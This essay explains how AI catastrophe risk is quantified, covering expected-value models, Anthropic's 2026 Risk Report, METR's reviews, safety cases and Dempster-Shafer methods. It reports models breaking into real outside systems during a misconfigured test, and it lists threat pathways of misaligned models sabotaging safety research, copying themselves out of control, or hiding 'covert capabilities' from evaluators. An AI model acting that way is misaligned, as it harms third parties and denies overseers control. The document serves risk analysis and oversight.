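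The first dollar of the baseline budget buys about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk reaches about 2.5%, or if society counts the welfare of one future generation the same size as the present one. On Jones's assumptions, counting that generation triples the value at stake, so the first dollar buys about $1.20 worth of safety.

Smaller precautions can be justified without this equation. At $10 million per life, a measure that costs each American $100 is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 100,000. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis of this kind already supports much more spending on catastrophes. They prefer it to arguments based on the size of the future, which would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think democratic governments can't use those arguments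 for that reason.

### Whose lives count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made both kinds of calculation. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises life expectancy when:

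(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

The 97% figure depends heavily on its inputs. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. People may also care less about distant years. If they discount future years at 3% a year, the 40 years are worth about 18 years today and the 1,400 years only about 33, so the threshold falls to 44%.

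Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should launch at such risks, because waiting while researchers make the system safer may be better. In his simplest timing model, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as that year's safety work saves more people than would die in the meantime, about 2.5% of the population. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%.

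Bostrom (2003) reached a very different recommendation in *Astronomical Waste* by counting everyone who might ever live. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that survives could too. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk that launching an AI causes a catastrophe from 20% to 15%. About 22% of the people alive now would die during the pause, and the life expectancy of the present population would fall from 1,120 years to about 940. Someone who counts only the present population should therefore favor launching at once. Someone who also counts a possible billion years of future people should favor waiting, because the pause loses ten years and gains an expected 50 million. People can therefore give opposite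 advice even when they agree on all the facts and probabilities.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people who care only about existing lives should put more emphasis on speed. His 2026 paper doesn't reverse his position, since it leaves the analysis that includes future people for later work. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, partly because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly run pause could increase the danger. His advice, as far as he gives any, is to develop the capability quickly and be prepared to pause before full deployment.

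Living people also have conflicting interests. An 80-year-old with heart disease has much more to gain from a quick launch than a healthy 20-year-old, who has time to wait for a safer one.

Giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. Jones lowered his discount rate for the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2. The acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but rose from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. He holds the birth rate fixed, so lower death rates make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future places enormous value on the extra people. The 91% also depends on the discount rate he chose. At that rate, the future with AI is worth about 11 times the future without it, and a slightly lower rate would have made that ratio far larger.

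### The dismal theorem

The problem is harder when the worst outcomes are so bad that the expected loss has no limit. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. When analysts have little data on extreme outcomes, the probabilities they should use have a "fat tail", which means that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. With a standard utility function, the amount society should be willing to give up now for a little extra consumption in a disaster may then be infinite.

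A simple example shows how this happens. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 16 times as much if it has halved twice. Suppose consumption halves once with probability 1/2, twice with probability 1/4, three times with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected value of an extra dollar is:

(1/2 × 4) + (1/4 × 16) + (1/8 × 64) + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …

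This sum grows without limit. But if the probabilities are 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, the disasters contribute 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, which totals about 0.67. Someone who has never seen such a disaster has little evidence about which set of probabilities is right, even though one gives an infinite total and the other a small one.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nobody has evidence about how people value consumption that close to zero. Taken literally, the theorem would also justify unlimited spending on any danger that could reduce consumption to zero, however unlikely, such as an asteroid strike.

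Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the choice of utility function. Jones avoids it by giving extinction a utility of zero, which makes the loss finite, at about $10 million per person. Weitzman knew that a limit like this would remove the infinity, but pointed out that the answer then depends on the limit. That is still a problem for AI, because economists derive the $10 million mostly from people's choices about small individual risks, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. We can infer little from these choices about what people would pay to prevent the death of everyone they know.

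### Pascal's mugging

Enormous gains cause a similar difficulty. In a story Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a huge reward. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying. But however unlikely he thinks it is that the mugger will keep the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

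Arguments from the size of the future can have the same form. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. In one of its examples, at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or 100 million. A government that accepted this would choose a programme with almost no chance of making a difference over one certain to save a million people.

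Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks even the tiniest chance of a great enough good above any modest good that is certain. Most people think this is a serious fault, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed, in a paper on tiny probabilities and enormous values, that the alternatives also have serious faults.

A 99% chance of saving a vast number of people seems better than a certainty of saving a million. Suppose we keep making exchanges like this, each time cutting the probability by 1% of its current value and greatly increasing the number of people saved. After 2,000 exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 500 million. If every exchange is an improvement, the last gamble must be better than the original certainty. To avoid that conclusion, you have to hold either that at some step no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it, or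 that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism as the least bad of these options. He argues that rejecting it leads to other strange results, such as making choices today depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which those choices cannot affect.

Jones's models contain two of the three positions. When γ is 1, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a higher γ, which limits how much risk greater wealth can justify. But his utility function doesn't limit the value of more people or longer lives, so a planner who hardly discounts the future still accepts a 91% risk of extinction.

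People routinely insure against events less likely than 0.1%, so a 0.1% chance of extinction isn't a Pascalian probability. The Pascalian problem arises when a single project has an extremely small effect on the risk and looks worthwhile only because so many people could exist in the future.

### Later risks

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, questions whether that number is close to right. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, which requires humanity to survive 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk of extinction can be no more than about 1 in 600,000 per century. Many people who emphasize these numbers put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

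Suppose the risk is *r* in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives, counting this one, is:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

With a 20% risk per century, the expected future lasts four centuries. At a billion lives per century, it contains 4 billion people instead of 10¹⁶. If we removed this century's risk and left the later ones unchanged, the expected future would grow from four centuries to five. With a 1% risk per century, it would grow from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so a higher estimate of the danger doesn't make eliminating this century's risk any more valuable. Thorstad develops this point in *High risk, low reward*. In this model, with a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years of civilisation at its present size, compared with the 10 million years in *Astronomical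 Waste*.

Thorstad applied the same correction to an earlier biosecurity estimate, which assumed that $250 billion would cut biological risk by 1%. In the most favourable of three versions, each year of life gained cost between 13 cents and $5. When he included a 20% risk of extinction in each century and assumed that the money reduces risk only in this one, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for good global health charities. He adds that the future population may be small even without a catastrophe. If birth rates settle at the low levels that many demographers expect, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

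The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. If humanity faces a 20% risk this century but only 1 in 10,000 in each later one, it can expect to last about 10,000 centuries once it gets through this one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then add about 10,000 years to humanity's expected future. Bostrom suggests that a safe superintelligence could lower later risk by helping to prevent wars and counter new weapons. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far and stay there. Anyone who uses the astronomical numbers has to make assumptions about risk levels a thousand years from now without any data on them.

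His criticism doesn't affect the calculations by Jones or by Shulman and Thornley, because they don't need a long future.

### Testing the inputs

Jones and Bostrom wrote out every step, so readers can check the arithmetic and replace any input they dispute. Doing so reveals the mismatch in Jones's safety budget and shows that a 3% discount rate more than halves Bostrom's 97%. When a new estimate of the danger appears, readers can rerun the calculation in minutes, whereas a long expert study might become obsolete. But neither author includes an adversary. Jones assumes that spending reduces risk along a smooth curve, with no attackers looking for a way round the new defences.

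Expected value can also measure how much information is worth. Suppose a government thinks the risk of extinction from a technology is equally likely to be 0.1% or 25%, and that the acceptable limit is Jones's 4.9%. The average risk is about 12.6%, so the government blocks the technology. A perfect test would have a 50% chance of showing that the risk is only 0.1%, in which case the government could go ahead and gain about 5% of the value of the future. The test is therefore worth about 2.5% of that value, the same as removing a 2.5% chance of extinction. Some other decision rules, such as maxmin, which compares worst cases, and minimax regret, don't average the risks in this way.

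Real tests are less reliable. In one scenario in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imperfect tests lengthen the average wait before launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cut the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and slightly raise the risk, because developers no longer delay systems that keep passing. Expected utility rises by about 3% to 4% in both scenarios.

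Few of the numerical results hold across the full range of inputs. In Jones's calculations, the acceptable risk ranges from under 2% to over 90%, and the safety budget can be zero. For a system with an 80% risk and safety work that removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's best delay is 14 years with no discounting and 76 years with a 3% discount rate.

Some narrower conclusions are much more stable. If γ is 2 or more and *v* is about 6, no increase in consumption alone justifies a one-time risk of extinction above about 7%. A precaution that costs each American $100 pays for itself if it removes 1/100 of a 0.1% risk or 1/25,000 of a 25% risk. Both groups of forecasters should therefore support cheap precautions that work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a separate model and also finds that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk.

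A short pause before launch is also favored under a range of assumptions when safety work is fast. If safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year and the risk starts at 20% or more, the best delay in Bostrom's analysis is between one and two years, whether or not the calculation includes discounting, improvements in the quality of life, or diminishing value of extra years. Someone who counts future generations would want to wait at least that long.

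## Company risk reports and their verbal ratings

An expected-value calculation requires a probability, and the companies that know most about advanced AI models rarely publish one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) instead rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" earlier in the year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October and accepted the rating, but its reasons are cause for concern if models improve.

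### The structure of the argument

Anthropic calls a model's internal processing misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes don't count. The rating covers the models that existed on 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use.

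Anthropic lists eight pathways to disaster. In one, a model sabotages research on AI safety. In another, it copies itself to computers outside the company's control, and in a third it undermines decisions in a major government. The total risk is then a sum:

total risk = risk from the eight pathways + risk from other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Anthropic divides the first term by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, which means that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each type is a product:

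risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls these equations accounting identities. They are true by definition and help only if someone can estimate their terms. Anthropic gives those estimates in words rather than numbers.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
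|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (chance and harm together) | | Low |

Eight numbered claims support these ratings. The most important is the first, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to assess and restrain a model. Several later claims depend on this one because they rely on the absence of any sign of severe misalignment as evidence that there is none.

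The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to show signs of misalignment. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. Finding no signs lowers that to about 1% if such a model would show them 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if it would show them 30% of the time.

Anthropic acknowledges that if the first claim is false, many of the others fail too. Like the reactor's backup valves, several claims could therefore fail from a single cause. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* made a simpler argument with four claims. Using eight claims makes the reasoning easier to check but doesn't double the support.

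### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had been qualifying its ratings for some time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in February 2026, and in April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than before. The qualifiers show that the company wanted to report changes smaller than one step on its scale.

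Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the full step to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic still thought its claims supported "very low" for the eight pathways, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

Uncertainty alone can justify a higher rating, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave in discussing the particle collider. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 when Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 when it isn't, raising the chance of a flaw from 10% to 20% nearly doubles the total risk, from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 480.

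A one-word rating such as "low" combines the size of the risk with the confidence behind the estimate, so readers can't tell whether the company has strong evidence that the risk is small or a weak argument that it is tiny. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence, and a company could easily do the same.

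Mowshowitz noticed a simpler reason why the total could not be "very low". Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts.

Anthropic's argument attaches no probability to "high" or "low", which makes the products hard to interpret. For known misalignment, the formula multiplies one "high" by two "lows". Two readers could both follow the argument correctly while one takes "low" to mean 1 in 10 and the other takes it to mean 1 in 100. The two lows would then multiply to 1 in 100 for the first reader and 1 in 10,000 for the second.

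### How people read words for probability

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when an American estimate called a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. After a State Department official told him the phrase had suggested much lower odds, Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

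A published key doesn't ensure that readers interpret verbal ratings as intended. The IPCC, for example, defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por reported an experiment in which people read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Many gave figures much closer to 50% than the official definitions allow, even when they could consult the key. Printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence worked better.

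People also assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is more severe, as Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011. A reader may therefore take "a low risk of catastrophe" to mean a higher probability than "a low risk of delay", whatever the writer intended. Or the reader may think of ordinary low risks, such as a 5% chance of rain, though 5% would be an appallingly high probability for a catastrophe.

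One online critic of Anthropic defined "low" risk as less than a 2% chance that the company causes an existential catastrophe, and doubts that any company can keep the risk that low at the current pace of development. A 2% chance of human extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Engineers would never call a 2% chance of a major reactor accident low. Anthropic hasn't endorsed the 2% threshold, but its wording doesn't rule it out.

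Using words is reasonable in some respects, because people would probably quote a figure such as 0.7% without its caveats, and a company can still use words to report that it thinks the risk has risen since its last report. But a company that wants to avoid false precision can give a broad range, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, as in some risk matrices. Others could then compare that range with the cost of a precaution or with another company's range, and could eventually check a long series of such forecasts against events, which they can't do with a rating of "low".

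### METR's agreement and its reasons

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or Anthropic's success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

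In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues classified the arguments a developer can make for a model's safety, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, and that it wouldn't try. METR's agreement rests mostly on the first argument, which weakens with each new generation of models.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 1% chance that a misaligned model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is:

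0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 1 in 2,000

If a later model has a 50% probability of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1 in 40, even though its alignment and the safeguards are unchanged. To keep the risk at 1 in 2,000, the company would have to make the product of the other two factors 50 times smaller. It would also need evidence that it had done so, and METR found this kind of evidence inadequate.

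The verdict also goes out of date quickly. METR published its review 14 weeks after the date Anthropic's rating was based on, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. An argument that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited has to be checked again for each new model.

METR had previously accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) found that this argument relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because its own tests had since suggested that the model couldn't do such work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported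 the model automating any of them.

In a separate review of the argument about sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) likewise thought several of the supporting claims were weak and relied partly on weeks of use without a major incident. Such evidence is good for judging a model already in use, but a company deciding whether to release its next model doesn't have it yet.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR now separately assesses how adequate the information is, how rigorous the analysis is and whether METR agrees with the claim. Separate assessments can show that a correct conclusion has a poor argument behind it, which a single rating would hide.

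For the August report, METR also examined automated research in more depth, with access to extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent because the rating and the threshold measure different things, but someone who read only the "low" rating would not learn that the models may have crossed the threshold.

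### Safety cases and what Anthropic calls its reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Operators have to persuade the regulator that an installation is safe, not only that they have followed a list of rules.

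A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a reactor estimates the probability of a core melt and ranks what contributes to it. A safety case is an argument that the reactor is safe enough to run. It divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. One of them may be that core melts happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, with the PRA as evidence. Others may concern operator training or inspection quality, for which nobody has a useful probability.

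This flexibility makes the method attractive for AI, but it also means that a weak argument can have the same layout as a strong one. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says the company chose "risk report" as a weaker term than "safety case", which in other industries implies rigorous methods based on decades of statistics. He says AI safety has not reached that level.

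Even in those industries, a safety case can give false comfort, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared the case had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and they had treated the work as paperwork.

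Good practice is meant to counter this. Engineers begin the case while they are still designing the system, so that the case can influence the design. They state the conditions in which the system will operate, list the reasons the argument might be wrong, and revise the case when something changes. An independent body then decides whether to accept it.

Critics argued in 2026 that AI safety cases had drifted from this established practice. Ziosi and colleagues made a similar complaint about new AI safety practices in general. In the August report, Anthropic keeps some of the strengths of the older practice by stating its claims openly and naming several ways they could be wrong. But a general-purpose model has no single stated use, and the company that wants to use it also writes the argument and chooses the rating. An outside reviewer working from the company's document can find gaps in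 the reasoning more easily than facts the company left out.

OpenAI adopted safety cases, which it described as evidence-based safety arguments, in November 2026. It said that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. If reviewers can block a model at the first review, the safety case comes early enough to affect the company's decisions, as it should in engineering. Much will depend on how strong an argument the reviewers require.

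### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Fault trees and many safety cases identify parts that might fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 was probably one of these accidents. The jolt of the legs unfolding produced a signal like the one for touching the ground, and the software responded as programmed, shutting off the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up.

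An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands they give and the information they get back. For every command, the analyst then asks when it would be unsafe to:

- give it;
- fail to give it;
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stop it too soon or continue it too long.

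Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could come about, for example because a manager has an out-of-date test result.

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents fit this approach well. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation and asked them to attack the systems there, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the internet. Telling a model to attack is fairly safe in a sealed environment, as is giving an internet connection to a model doing ordinary office work, but combining the two was dangerous. An analyst using STPA would ask when "start the test" is an unsafe command, and one answer is "when nobody has confirmed that the environment is sealed". The analyst doesn't need any failure rates to reach that answer.

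That is a considerable advantage for loss of control, for which there are hardly any failure rates. In 2026, Carlucci and colleagues judged that quantitative modelling was not ready for this risk, although SaferAI had proposed extending its cyberattack method to it. Their judgment is understandable, because SaferAI started from attack records and loss of control has no comparable records.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that companies' public safety frameworks leave some duties without a named owner. For example, if a framework calls for restricting a model after a dangerous discovery but doesn't name who must order the restriction, each team may reasonably wait for another to act. A fault tree of technical failures could easily miss this gap, because an unassigned duty is not a component that can fail. On an STPA diagram, the duty appears as a command that nobody is responsible for giving.

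STPA relies on the analyst to draw the diagram correctly, and the diagram will miss a connection if a model finds an unexpected way to influence its surroundings. The method also produces long lists of unsafe commands without identifying which are likely, so a company with limited staff still has to judge roughly how probable they are to decide where to start. It doesn't need that judgment to assign someone a duty that nobody currently has.

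## Belief, plausibility and ranges of probability

Like Anthropic's rating of "low", a single percentage doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn is a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

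### A die with three unseen sides

Lohn uses a six-sided die to show that three similar-sounding questions about the next roll have different answers. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one of them has a star. Your *belief* in rolling a star measures the evidence for it. You know of one star among six sides, so your belief is 1/6, or 17%. The *plausibility* of a star is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it. You know that two sides have no star, so the plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. If someone asks for a single probability, you might assume that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones and answer 1/3.

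The gap between 17% and 67% comes from the three unseen sides. If you look at them, belief, plausibility and probability all become the same number. Until then, the 1/3 depends on an assumption that the 17% and 67% don't require. Someone who thinks each unseen side is equally likely to be starred or blank would expect two and a half stars on the die and answer 42%.

Belief and plausibility come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer expanded in a 1976 book. In ordinary probability, anyone who is 80% sure that a suspect is guilty must be 20% sure that he is innocent. Dempster-Shafer theory drops this requirement. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses the suspect, that supports an 80% belief in his guilt. The other 20% isn't evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

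### Two meanings of 25%

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is how certain the expert is that a catastrophe will happen, N is how certain they are that it won't, and I is their ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I. Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with this formula:

p = C / (C + N)

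Ignorance drops out of the formula, so experts in very different positions can give the same probability:

- [0.25, 0.75, 0] gives 0.25 / 1 = 25%
- [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 0.001 / 0.004 = 25%

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is a matter of chance, like drawing a heart from a pack of cards. The second knows almost nothing, and the little evidence they have is three to one against catastrophe. If the second expert finds slightly more evidence of danger, so that C rises from 0.001 to 0.003, their probability of catastrophe rises from 25% to 50%. The same amount of evidence would hardly change the first expert's estimate. A government therefore has a much better reason to pay for research if it hears "25%" from the second expert.

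The second 25% also depends on the formula. An analyst who split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would get 49.9% from the same triplet.

Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so motivate stronger policies. For the second expert, the plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%, but the plausibility of *no* catastrophe (N + I) is 99.9%. Both are high because the expert can't rule out much, so quoting only one will mislead people.

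Lohn also applies the triplets to the sceptical and concerned forecasters whose estimates differed 250-fold. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, although belief in catastrophe is 0.0005 in both. Two groups with these views would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, since their arguments suggest they also differ on the case for catastrophe, but nobody asked them the extra question that would settle it.

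The answers to such questions would still be guesses. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had much more practice with probabilities. Belief and plausibility are also harder to score, because an expert who always gives a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100% will never be wrong but provides no useful information.

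### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A's triplet is [0.20, 0.10, 0.70] and expert B's is [0.05, 0.60, 0.35]. These numbers are invented. Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

| | B: catastrophe (0.05) | B: none (0.60) | B: ignorant (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.20)** | catastrophe 0.01 | conflict 0.12 | catastrophe 0.07 |
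| **A: none (0.10)** | conflict 0.005 | none 0.06 | none 0.035 |
| **A: ignorant (0.70)** | catastrophe 0.035 | none 0.42 | ignorant 0.245 |

If one expert is ignorant, the other's view stands, but if one is certain of catastrophe and the other is certain there will be none, they conflict. The conflict totals 0.125, which leaves 0.115 for catastrophe, 0.515 for no catastrophe and 0.245 for ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.125, which gives about [0.13, 0.59, 0.28]. Belief in catastrophe is therefore 13%, and its plausibility, which also includes the 28% for ignorance, is 41%.

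The computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed adding the conflict to ignorance instead. His rule gives [0.115, 0.515, 0.37], which lowers belief slightly, to 11.5%, and raises plausibility to about 49%.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, point out that combining a piece of evidence with itself under Dempster's rule changes the result. Suppose ten experts read the same worrying paper and each reports [0.05, 0, 0.95]. Dempster's rule treats their reports as ten independent pieces of evidence and raises the belief in catastrophe to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so this error would be easy to make.

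Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who share their evidence. This method takes a geometric average of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to 1. The ten identical reports would still give 5%.

How an analyst fills in the triplets can matter more than the choice of rule. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 32%, because each has some evidence of danger and none of safety. If both assign the remainder to no catastrophe, the combined belief is only 4.2%, because each has strong evidence of safety. An analyst who knows only the 15% and the 20% can't tell which case applies.

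### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published a counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of meningitis and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% probability of concussion and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the tumour that both doctors thought very unlikely becomes certain. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million.

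A defender of the rule can reply that its result follows from the doctors' opinions. The first has completely ruled out concussion and the second has completely ruled out meningitis, so if both are perfectly reliable, only the tumour remains. An analyst can allow for doctors' mistakes by moving part of each opinion to ignorance before combining them. If each doctor is 90% reliable, belief in the tumour falls from 100% to 1%, and meningitis and concussion get about 47% each. This fixes the example, but it also shows how much the result can depend on a guessed reliability figure. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that analysts have no theoretical way to decide beforehand when they can trust the rule.

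Zadeh thought that analysts should refuse to combine some sources. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu proposed a test. Roughly, each expert labels each of 100 possible futures "catastrophe", "none" or "don't know", and analysts may combine two experts only if there is some way to assign the labels so that the experts never contradict each other. Experts A and B pass because they have plenty of "don't know" labels. Lohn's 15% and 20% experts fail if neither has any "don't know" labels, because one labels 15 futures "catastrophe" and the other labels 20, so they must contradict each other on at least five. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Yen replied with a different model of the theory in which this restriction doesn't apply.

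AI forecasts can produce a similar problem with only two outcomes. Suppose one expert's triplet is [0.99, 0.01, 0] and another's is [0.01, 0.99, 0]. Dempster's rule gives [0.5, 0.5, 0], as though the experts together knew the two outcomes were equally likely. Yager's rule gives about [0.01, 0.01, 0.98], which is a much better description of what an outsider has learned from them.

Lohn presents both rules without choosing between them. He says the right one depends on whether the sources are independent and why they conflict. He acknowledges that some cases produce paradoxical results and calls the variety of answers "an important shortcoming". Yager's rule seems the safer default where experts disagree as much as they do about AI, because it keeps the disagreement in the result instead of discarding it.

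### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Lohn's proposal helps experts describe uncertainty, but a government still needs a way to make decisions under it. Much of the work on such decisions uses imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief as a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The members may all assign the same probability to a fair coin landing heads but widely different probabilities to outcomes involving AI.

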